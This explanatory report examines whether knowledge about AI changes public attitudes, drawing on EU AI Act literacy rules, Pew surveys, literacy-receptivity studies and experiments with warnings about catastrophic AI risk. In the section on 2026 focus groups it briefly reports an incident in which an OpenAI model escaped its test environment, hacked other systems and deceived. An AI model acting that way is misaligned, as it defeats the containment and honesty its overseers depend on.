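| Do its authors state their uncertainties, interests and past mistakes? | Partly: lawmakers acknowledged that the first version was too burdensome | They state the national interest openly, but no uncertainty or risk | Partly: the course is about AI's errors, and schools want to avoid repeating mistakes made with social media |

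None of the three rests on the full deficit model. The American order comes closest to treating distrust as a lack of knowledge, because its premise is that exposure to AI will make people enthusiastic about it. Charleston's schools come closest to treating complacency that way, but only complacency about whether to believe what a chatbot writes. None of the three aims to make people more afraid of advanced AI. The EU's definition of AI literacy refers generally to risks and possible harm, but does not explicitly mention the catastrophic risks that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

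### How companies sell the training, and what people learn

Article 4 is neutral and does not require courses to increase AI use, but organisations choose the content, so their courses can still aim to persuade. Some sellers present literacy mainly as a way to get more use out of AI. First AI Movers, a consultancy, tells small firms that literacy turns access to tools into "repeatable performance" and prevents the outcome "we bought AI, nothing changed". This pitch treats reluctance as ignorance, since it assumes that staff who leave a tool unused don't know how to use it. They may instead have found it slow or fear that it will replace them.

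OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make similar pitches to schools, offering training sessions in how to use their own tools, according to the Associated Press. The Star's *'AI literacy' is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026) notes that the technology industry has urged schools to teach each new kind of product since personal computers arrived in the late 1970s. Other sellers are more careful. Provimedia, a German training company, tells customers in *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* that the law does not require a certificate.

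Advertisements show what sellers think will attract buyers, and a course may be better or worse than its advertisement. Interface states that corporate training often puts productivity and tool use ahead of AI's limits, potential harms and legal duties. It gives no figures, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The Commission's public collection of literacy programmes uses descriptions that organisations submitted themselves, and an employer with a thin course has little reason to submit one. The Commission neither evaluates nor endorses the descriptions.

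It isn't even clear how many people get any training. Scilife's *AI literacy in life sciences* cites a survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, which found that 15% of people in eleven member states had done any education or training in AI skills in the previous year. Showing whether Article 4 made a difference would require comparable figures from before and after February 2025. Even then, training might have grown without the law, because companies were adopting AI rapidly in the same period. Interface reports that the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

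Measuring what people learn is harder still. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated tests were for students and the general population, that few had undergone more than basic checks, and that none had been tested across cultures. Interface therefore advises the EU to develop a reliable test before introducing certificates, which could otherwise reward people for attending courses that teach little. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, reports that research on how AI can help students is also extremely limited. Whether lessons about AI make students better at judging it is a separate question.

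Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing records. The Bundesnetzagentur advises companies to note the content and length of each course, so researchers could take a random sample of those records and count how many courses cover harm to affected persons, or when not to use AI, and how many only teach prompting. To find out what people learn, they could adapt the randomised trial that would test whether using AI builds trust. Companies would train a random half of their staff first, and both halves would then do realistic work containing planted errors.

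The German government must evaluate its implementing law within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. The law requires the evaluation to cover how the supervising authorities are structured and how they work together, but not whether anyone's understanding of AI has improved.

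## Does knowing more about AI change how people feel about it?

According to the deficit model, people are uneasy about AI because they know too little about it. If so, people who know more should be less worried about AI and more willing to use it. In the most detailed research on the question, people who knew more about AI were slightly less afraid of it but less willing to use it for most tasks.

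### Concern and chatbot use in the United States

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned than excited in each year:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
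|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed at about half since then. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in June 2026.

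Americans became much more familiar with AI in the same period. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots. The share using ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023, to 44%, though the exact increase is uncertain because Pew changed the question's wording in 2026. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48%. Yet concern did not fall back to its earlier level.

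Young adults use AI most and also expect the most harm from it. In February, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the older group. The gap is partly because more of the older group said they were not sure. Excluding people in both groups who gave that answer, the figures are 52% and 44%.

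Worry about jobs is one likely reason for young people's pessimism. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Some young people may also dislike what they have seen of AI. A quarter of young people told Pew that chatbots helped their creativity, and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Opinion in the older groups was more clearly favourable.

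### What national figures cannot show

These figures are evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI reassures everyone, but they cannot show how learning about AI affects an individual, because bad news may have outweighed any reassurance.

National concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Chatbot use grew in both groups, so it cannot be the only thing that changed their views. The groups' membership changed too, since someone who was 28 in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026.

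The age figures also don't show whether the young people who use chatbots are the ones who expect harm. Those who expect harm may mostly be people who don't use chatbots. In a group of 100 young adults who answered as Pew's respondents did, 66 would use chatbots and 48 would expect AI to harm society. If all 34 non-users were among the 48, only 14 of the 66 users (21%) would expect harm. If none of them were, 48 of the 66 users (73%) would. The published totals fit either extreme and anything in between, so they are compatible with the Tony Blair Institute's finding that British workers who used AI were more positive about it than those who did not.

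An earlier Pew survey makes it possible to estimate how much growing awareness could have contributed to the trend. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* compares August 2023 with December 2022:

| How much people had heard about AI | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 39% | 58% |

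In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than people who had heard a little, as the deficit model predicts. Between the surveys, the share who had heard a lot grew by 7 points. If the only change had been that these people moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted their new group's views, national concern would have fallen by about half a point (7% of adults × a difference of 8 points). It rose by 14 points because both groups became much more worried, so whatever caused the rise had a far greater effect than the difference in awareness.

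Pew may already have the data to check whether the same people became more or less concerned about AI after they started using chatbots, because its respondents belong to a panel whose members take surveys regularly. This comparison would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as personality, but not the effect of events. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot because her employer has announced job cuts may become more worried because of the cuts rather than the chatbot.

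### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener on it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that about two-thirds to three-quarters of each of four groups guessed that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more. The researchers also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

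Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies, most of which found the opposite. They defined AI literacy as what people actually know about AI, and measured it with tests in six of the studies. One test had 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as where companies use AI, how it works and what regulations require. The other had 17 questions, one for each competency in Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy. Tully and colleagues had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT draft those questions, then chose the best.

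The outcome was receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI or let it do a task. This is not the same as being unconcerned about AI.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change in receptivity with more AI literacy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI products | 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a national AI skills index | 36% (between countries) |
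| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments (1–5) | 0.05 lower per right answer | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online participants | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | 0.09 lower per right answer | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks (1–7) | 0.10 lower per right answer | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements from Study 1 (1–7) | 0.04 lower per right answer | 0.5% |
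| 6 | 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | 0.05 lower per right answer | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person for ten tasks (1–7) | 0.12 lower or 0.08 higher per right answer, depending on the tasks | Differs by task |

The last column shows the share of variation explained, calculated with the standard formula t² ÷ (t² + n − 2), where n is the number of participants or countries and t is the estimated link divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). In Study 4, t was −10.8, which gives 117 ÷ (117 + 1,004), or about 10%. Across Studies 2 to 6, differences in AI literacy left about 90% or more of the variation between individuals unexplained.

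The country comparison is the weakest evidence about individuals. It used an index of AI talent that combines job titles, programming activity and courses taken, so it largely reflects how many specialists a country has. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Rich countries also tend to have more engineers and more sceptical publics. When Tully and colleagues controlled for life expectancy, schooling and income together, the link shrank by about two-fifths but did not disappear.

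The study of undergraduates comes closer to a real decision. Each student saw a one-page report that ChatGPT had written about a war, then said how far they would rely on the chatbot for an opinion piece, a history report, a poem and a story. They answered on a five-point scale, from not using it at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students with ten more right answers scored half a point lower. They may have been more conscientious, and so both better at tests and less willing to let a chatbot do their homework.

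Study 3 tested a version of that explanation by also giving participants a general knowledge quiz. People who knew more about history, biology, geography and literature did use AI less. But when the researchers compared people with similar general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology, those with higher AI literacy still reported using AI less. Using AI ought to teach people something about it, which by itself would produce the opposite link.

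Careless answers are another possible explanation. Someone who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the test and will also appear to use AI fairly often. Random answers average 3 on a five-point scale, while the average participant in Study 3 scored only about 1.8. A few such people could make it look as if people who know less about AI use it more. Tully and colleagues used attention checks in all six studies of individuals to guard against this. In the student study, 42% failed the check, but excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

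### Why AI can seem magical

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to how impressive AI seems to people who do not know how it works. Someone with little AI literacy who learns that a system can predict whether a joke will be funny may think it has a sense of humour. Someone who knows that the system looks for patterns in earlier jokes will find this less remarkable, much as a magic trick loses its appeal once the audience knows how it is done.

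To test this, participants in Study 4 rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower AI literacy agreed more, and people who agreed more were more willing to let AI do the tasks. The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides a link into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that does not:

total link = direct link + (a × b)

Here a is how much one more right answer changes the belief that AI is magical, and b is how much that belief changes receptivity among people with the same test score. The total link between test score and receptivity was −0.10 points per right answer, and the likely range for a × b was −0.03 to −0.01. Seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link in that study, leaving most of it unexplained. Study 5 added feelings of awe as another step. The path through magic and awe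 was about as large as the whole link in that study, but the whole link was much smaller.

Mediation analysis assumes that the steps happen in the proposed order, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting. Some people may call AI magical because they already love it.

Comparing different tasks gives better evidence. If magic is the explanation, the link should be weaker for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, because AI doing them would be less surprising. Study 6 covered 26 tasks, from hiring employees to recommending a romantic partner, and found a weaker link for tasks that people considered objective. Study 7 randomly assigned people to one of two sets of tasks from the same fields. In journalism, for example, one group considered AI writing an opinionated editorial and the other considered it checking facts and sources. People with higher AI literacy were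 less willing to let AI do the human-seeming tasks, but more willing to let it do the others.

This reversal makes it hard to say that AI literacy simply makes people more or less receptive to AI. A more natural reading is that people who know more distinguish more sharply between uses. A good AI course would also teach this, but a company that wanted its staff to use AI for everything could mistake their selectiveness for resistance.

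The results conflict with the hopes of people who want to "demystify" AI to encourage its use, as the American executive order and the Tony Blair Institute do. Tully and colleagues warn that making AI less mysterious may reduce its appeal. They suggest that companies could instead promote "an aura of magic" to customers with low AI literacy, though they say they do not want companies to exploit these customers. Promoting this aura would be hard to reconcile with honest communication, because the aura depends partly on people crediting AI with qualities it does not have.

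Americans who do not use chatbots are more likely to cite a lack of interest than a lack of knowledge. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use chatbots. However, people are not always good judges of their own motives, and a course might create interest where there was none.

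### Less fear among people who know more

Study 5 also measured fear, and here the result supports the deficit model. Participants rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or make them lose their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. People with lower AI literacy were more afraid, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each question they got wrong. They also thought AI was less capable, yet they were slightly more receptive to it.

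Someone with little AI literacy may find AI frightening, magical and attractive all at once. Survey results would support the deficit model if researchers asked only about fear, but contradict it if they asked only about willingness to use AI.

The link with fear was also weak. By the formula above, test scores explained about 1.3% of the variation in fear, so two people with the same test score could differ in their fear almost as much as any two participants. This is consistent with the 2008 meta-analysis, which found that science knowledge explained very little of people's attitudes to science. A fear score also combines different worries. An AI researcher might score low because she thinks people will always find work and companionship, yet still believe that AI could escape human control.

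### Knowledge and support for regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that people who knew more about AI wanted more regulation of it. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some people who think the public misunderstands AI, including Long and Magerko, have worried that the misunderstanding will lead to bad regulation. But if demand for regulation came mainly from ignorance, people who know more should want less of it.

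The survey had two main outcomes. Respondents first rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Afterwards, three factual questions asked them to pick out face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg counted the 23% who got all three right as having high knowledge.

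On the scale from 1 to 7, people with high knowledge scored 0.257 points higher than others with the same country, age, education, income and several other characteristics. In a separate calculation, they also had about 1.7 times the odds of scoring 5 or more, which means agreeing at least to some extent (the coefficient was 0.515, and e^0.515 ≈ 1.7). If 70% of people with less knowledge agreed, about 80% of otherwise similar people with high knowledge would.

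These positive coefficients do not mean that knowledge makes people more worried, because the calculation compares more and less knowledgeable people who gave similar answers about whether AI is a risk or an opportunity. People can like a technology and want rules for it, just as someone can enjoy flying and want strict rules for aircraft maintenance. Seeing AI as a high risk had a coefficient of 0.634 on the same scale, more than twice that of knowledge.

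When choosing between proposals, people overall preferred those that promoted safety over those that promoted innovation by 12 percentage points, and this preference was similar among people with high and low knowledge of AI. People with high knowledge favoured governments over technology firms more strongly than those with low knowledge did. Ignorance of AI therefore does not seem to explain why the public puts safety first.

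Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons before collecting the data, so the comparisons are exploratory. Inattention could also have exaggerated the link between knowledge and support for regulation, because respondents who weren't reading would fail the quiz and give middling answers about regulation. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the general preference for safety held among those who passed.

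### Experts and the public

The best evidence for the deficit model is that AI experts are far more optimistic than the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences.

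| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
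| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

These gaps are much larger than anything in the studies of tested knowledge. At least some of the difference probably comes from what experts know. An expert can see why some alarming stories about AI are wrong, and may know of useful applications that never reach the news.

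But experts differ from the public in much more than knowledge. They work in AI, so many of them gain from its growth in ways that a bookkeeper or an illustrator does not. People who expected AI to do great harm were probably less likely to enter the field, although some enter it to study those harms. Experts' views also vary with where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

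Gender explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%, still far above the public's 17%. The difference between male and female experts also shows that people with expert knowledge of AI can differ widely in their overall judgement of it.

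The agreement between experts and the public in the last three rows of the table is also hard to explain if ignorance causes public concern. Experts know much more about inaccurate output and bias than the public does, but are just as worried about them. Experts sometimes expect more harm than the public does. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of adults.

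Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, drawn from a list of 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value.

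Facts can change people's estimates of a risk, but people who accept the same facts can still disagree about how much the risk should count. Two patients might agree that an AI system for reading scans finds more tumours and causes more needless operations, but disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the harm. If experts and the public differ in this way, teaching everyone the same facts would not fully close the gap between their views. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison of expert and public views on nanotechnology, which concluded that differences in knowledge did not fully explain the gap in perceived risk.

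The other studies that Brauner and colleagues review have mixed results. One found that computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public did, but people who choose to study computer science were probably keener on technology from the start. Another found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more. But a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Brauner and colleagues suggest that these people may approach the technology more critically.

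### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as knowledge. Surveys often ask people how much they have heard about AI or how confident they are in using it, because that takes one question instead of a 25-question test. The answers measure interest and self-confidence as well as knowledge. An enthusiast who watches videos about AI every evening will say he has heard a lot, even if the videos are inaccurate, and his enthusiasm will then seem to result from knowledge.

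Self-rated awareness does not separate optimists from pessimists very well in any case. In the 2026 Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years:

| How much people had heard about AI | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 32% | 39% | 8% |
| A little | 13% | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| Nothing | 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |

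People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect good effects than people who had heard a little, but almost as likely to expect bad ones. The groups differed most clearly in how many people were unsure. Only 127 respondents had heard nothing, so their figures are rough, but half of them had no view of AI's future to correct. This fits Fischhoff's idea that learning about a technology can strengthen people's feelings for or against it.

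Men were more likely than women to say they had heard a lot about AI (55% and 41%), and less likely to expect it to harm society (36% and 43%). Some of the apparent effect of awareness may therefore come from other differences between men and women. People with higher incomes also said they had heard more about AI, and they expected less harm from it. They may have less to lose from automation.

Tests avoid the problem of people overrating their own knowledge, but a score depends on which questions are asked. Someone can learn from a headline that Anthropic is an AI company without knowing how a model produces an answer, and someone who knows exactly how a model works may know nothing about who owns its training data. Tully and colleagues analysed questions on technical knowledge, AI's limitations and ethics separately and found similar results for each. But people who did well on one kind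 usually did well on the others, so these tests can't show what would happen if a course taught only one kind of knowledge.

### A trial that could settle the question

All of this research compares people who already differed in what they knew. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals that people saw, and Tully and colleagues randomly varied the tasks, but neither team changed anyone's knowledge. Tully and colleagues explain that raising AI literacy is difficult, especially in a short time, and call for research on how literacy courses affect receptivity to AI. To find out whether ignorance causes people's attitudes, researchers would need to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and compare their attitudes with those of a group that wasn't taught.

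The trial would need at least three groups. One would take a course on how AI works and where it fails, another would take a course on who builds AI and how people can influence its use, and a comparison group would take an equally long course on an unrelated subject, such as personal finance. The comparison group is needed because ten pleasant hours with a good teacher may make people feel more positive about many things. Teachers of the AI courses would have to avoid recommending any attitude to AI, or the trial would test the effect of persuasion instead of knowledge.

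Everyone would take a knowledge test before the course, just after it and six months later. Each time, they would also answer separate questions about concern, receptivity and support for regulation. The results would be more convincing if researchers also gave each person a practical choice, such as whether to get help with a real letter of complaint from a person or an AI system.

Such a trial would have to be large. In Study 5, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test (about 2.3 more right answers out of 17) were 0.11 standard deviations less afraid of AI. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose that knowledge causes the whole of this difference and that a course raises scores by 2.3 answers. The number of people needed in each group is then:

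2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.11² ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A trial with 50 students in each group would probably detect no effect even if the deficit model were partly right.

A change in attitude after the course would show that knowledge can affect attitudes, but the deficit model also says that ignorance explains the attitudes people have now. Researchers could estimate how much it explains by combining the trial with a survey of experts and the public:

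share of the gap due to knowledge = (effect of one more right answer × difference in right answers) ÷ difference in concern

Suppose the course helps people get four more answers right and lowers their concern by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.05 points per answer. If experts get six more answers right than the public and are 1.5 points less concerned, knowledge would account for 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, or 20% of the gap in concern. The other 80% would have to come from something else, such as experts' careers or the weight they give to risk. If the course instead made people more concerned, teaching the public what experts know would widen the gap.

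## Do warnings about AI change minds?

The deficit model's third claim is that supplying the facts will change people's attitudes. Researchers can test part of this claim by showing people a warning about AI and asking what they think afterwards. In most experiments on catastrophic risk, a warning raised people's estimates of the danger, usually modestly. Fewer researchers have asked whether a warning changes which policies people support, and there is almost no evidence on whether it changes what they do.

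### Before and after an article

The Existential Risk Observatory ran an early set of these surveys in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch people online, in ten groups of 50, and asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. Each group then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

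The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. According to its report *AI X-risk in the News*, a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, and a Fox News article raised it by about 4. The group's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who wanted laboratories to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months also rose, from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%.

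These surveys had no comparison group. Respondents answered the same question before and after reading an alarming article, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Thinking about extinction for ten minutes might also have changed their answers. A group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise came from the warning.

The Observatory noticed that items from The Economist, CNN and other outlets that most participants trusted did better than items from Fox News, which fewer trusted. But the items also made different arguments, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the outlet from that of the arguments.

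### A sham argument and a list of objections

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one short argument, and estimated again. One of the arguments was a sham. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points.

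The sham argument was supposedly about how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but only two were less effective at raising their estimates. How compelling people find a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it has given them a reason to change their minds.

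In the first of the four polls, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When the researchers left the counterarguments out of later polls, estimates rose overall. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in 80 such polls, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The evidence that the counterarguments caused it is weaker, because the researchers compared separate polls and did not randomly decide who saw the counterarguments. AI Impacts itself calls the work "small and scrappy".

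If the result holds up, it is a problem for the deficit model's assumption that information pushes people in one direction. Participants who saw the counterarguments had more information than those who did not, and ended up less worried. Most of the articles and videos in the Observatory's surveys were warnings, so the surveys mainly show how people react to hearing one side. They do not show what people would think if they knew the debate well.

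Participants also gave much lower estimates when they chose from a set of ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. Many people probably have no settled estimate that a warning could change.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after:

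| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Altogether 29 people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The deficit model predicts that people with the least information will change their estimates most, but so does the simpler idea that people without firm opinions are easy to persuade.

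About 180 people chose to attend a talk on a book with a title about everyone dying, and about half of them completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to hear such an argument may be unusually ready to accept it, and those who disliked the talk may have left without answering the second survey. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a random group of Americans would respond. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study.

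The audience's estimates were already well above those of most AI researchers, and the talk raised them further. In a 2023 survey, researchers who answered a similar question gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16%. The comparison is rough, because respondents to the Harvard survey had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

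### Fear, hope and headlines

Random assignment deals with most of the problems in the before-and-after surveys. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a comparison group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was fearful, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants gave their views only after reading, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

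The fearful article raised people's perception of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the comparison group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Compared with readers of the fearful article, readers of the hopeful one found their article more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work.

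People may support a policy only if they believe it can reduce a danger, and a frightening article does not necessarily give them that belief. But Johanna tested only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the difference in results. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger study, with three experiments in 2024 and 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with the opening lines of the articles. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 and 0.28 points in the two experiments that measured this on a five-point scale.

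Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as many critics fear. They found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not appear in the next, larger experiment. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

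### Choosing messages by their pull

Campaigners may care more about whether a warning gets people to act than about whether people believe it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction, with three on each theme.

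In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). In its simplest form, a message's score in such a test is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

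The method ranks messages but cannot show that any of them works, because one of the 18 would have come first even if none had made people less indifferent. The ranking also depends on what people judge compelling, and in AI Impacts' polls they favoured an argument about music. Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

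Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Reminders of death make people anxious, so they dismiss the message or cling more tightly to what they already believe.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** A story in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic to people who expect steady change.
- **Lack of personal reference points.** People engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

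Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their results fit the explanation based on lack of personal experience better than the one based on avoidance of death. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute its success to memories of the Second World War, another explanation based on experience.

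Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real event can supply some of the missing experience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

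This comes close to what the deficit model predicts, because people lacked a fact and changed their minds when they heard it. But the evidence is weak, since Engagious does not report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. In July, participants had also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they did not need a new belief about catastrophe to support them.

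### Two accurate texts with opposite effects

A framing effect occurs when the choice of which facts or words to stress changes people's opinions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured one in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. A comparison group read neither text. The researchers measured each outcome on a scale from −100 to 100:

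| Outcome | Effect of the positive text | Effect of the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use chatbots more in the next six months | −0.6 (may be chance) | −9.3 |

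The negative text changed belief roughly five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The positive text had a large effect on support for subsidies, perhaps because the text and the subsidies were both about energy use in buildings. The two texts covered different subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether good or bad news has a larger effect in general.

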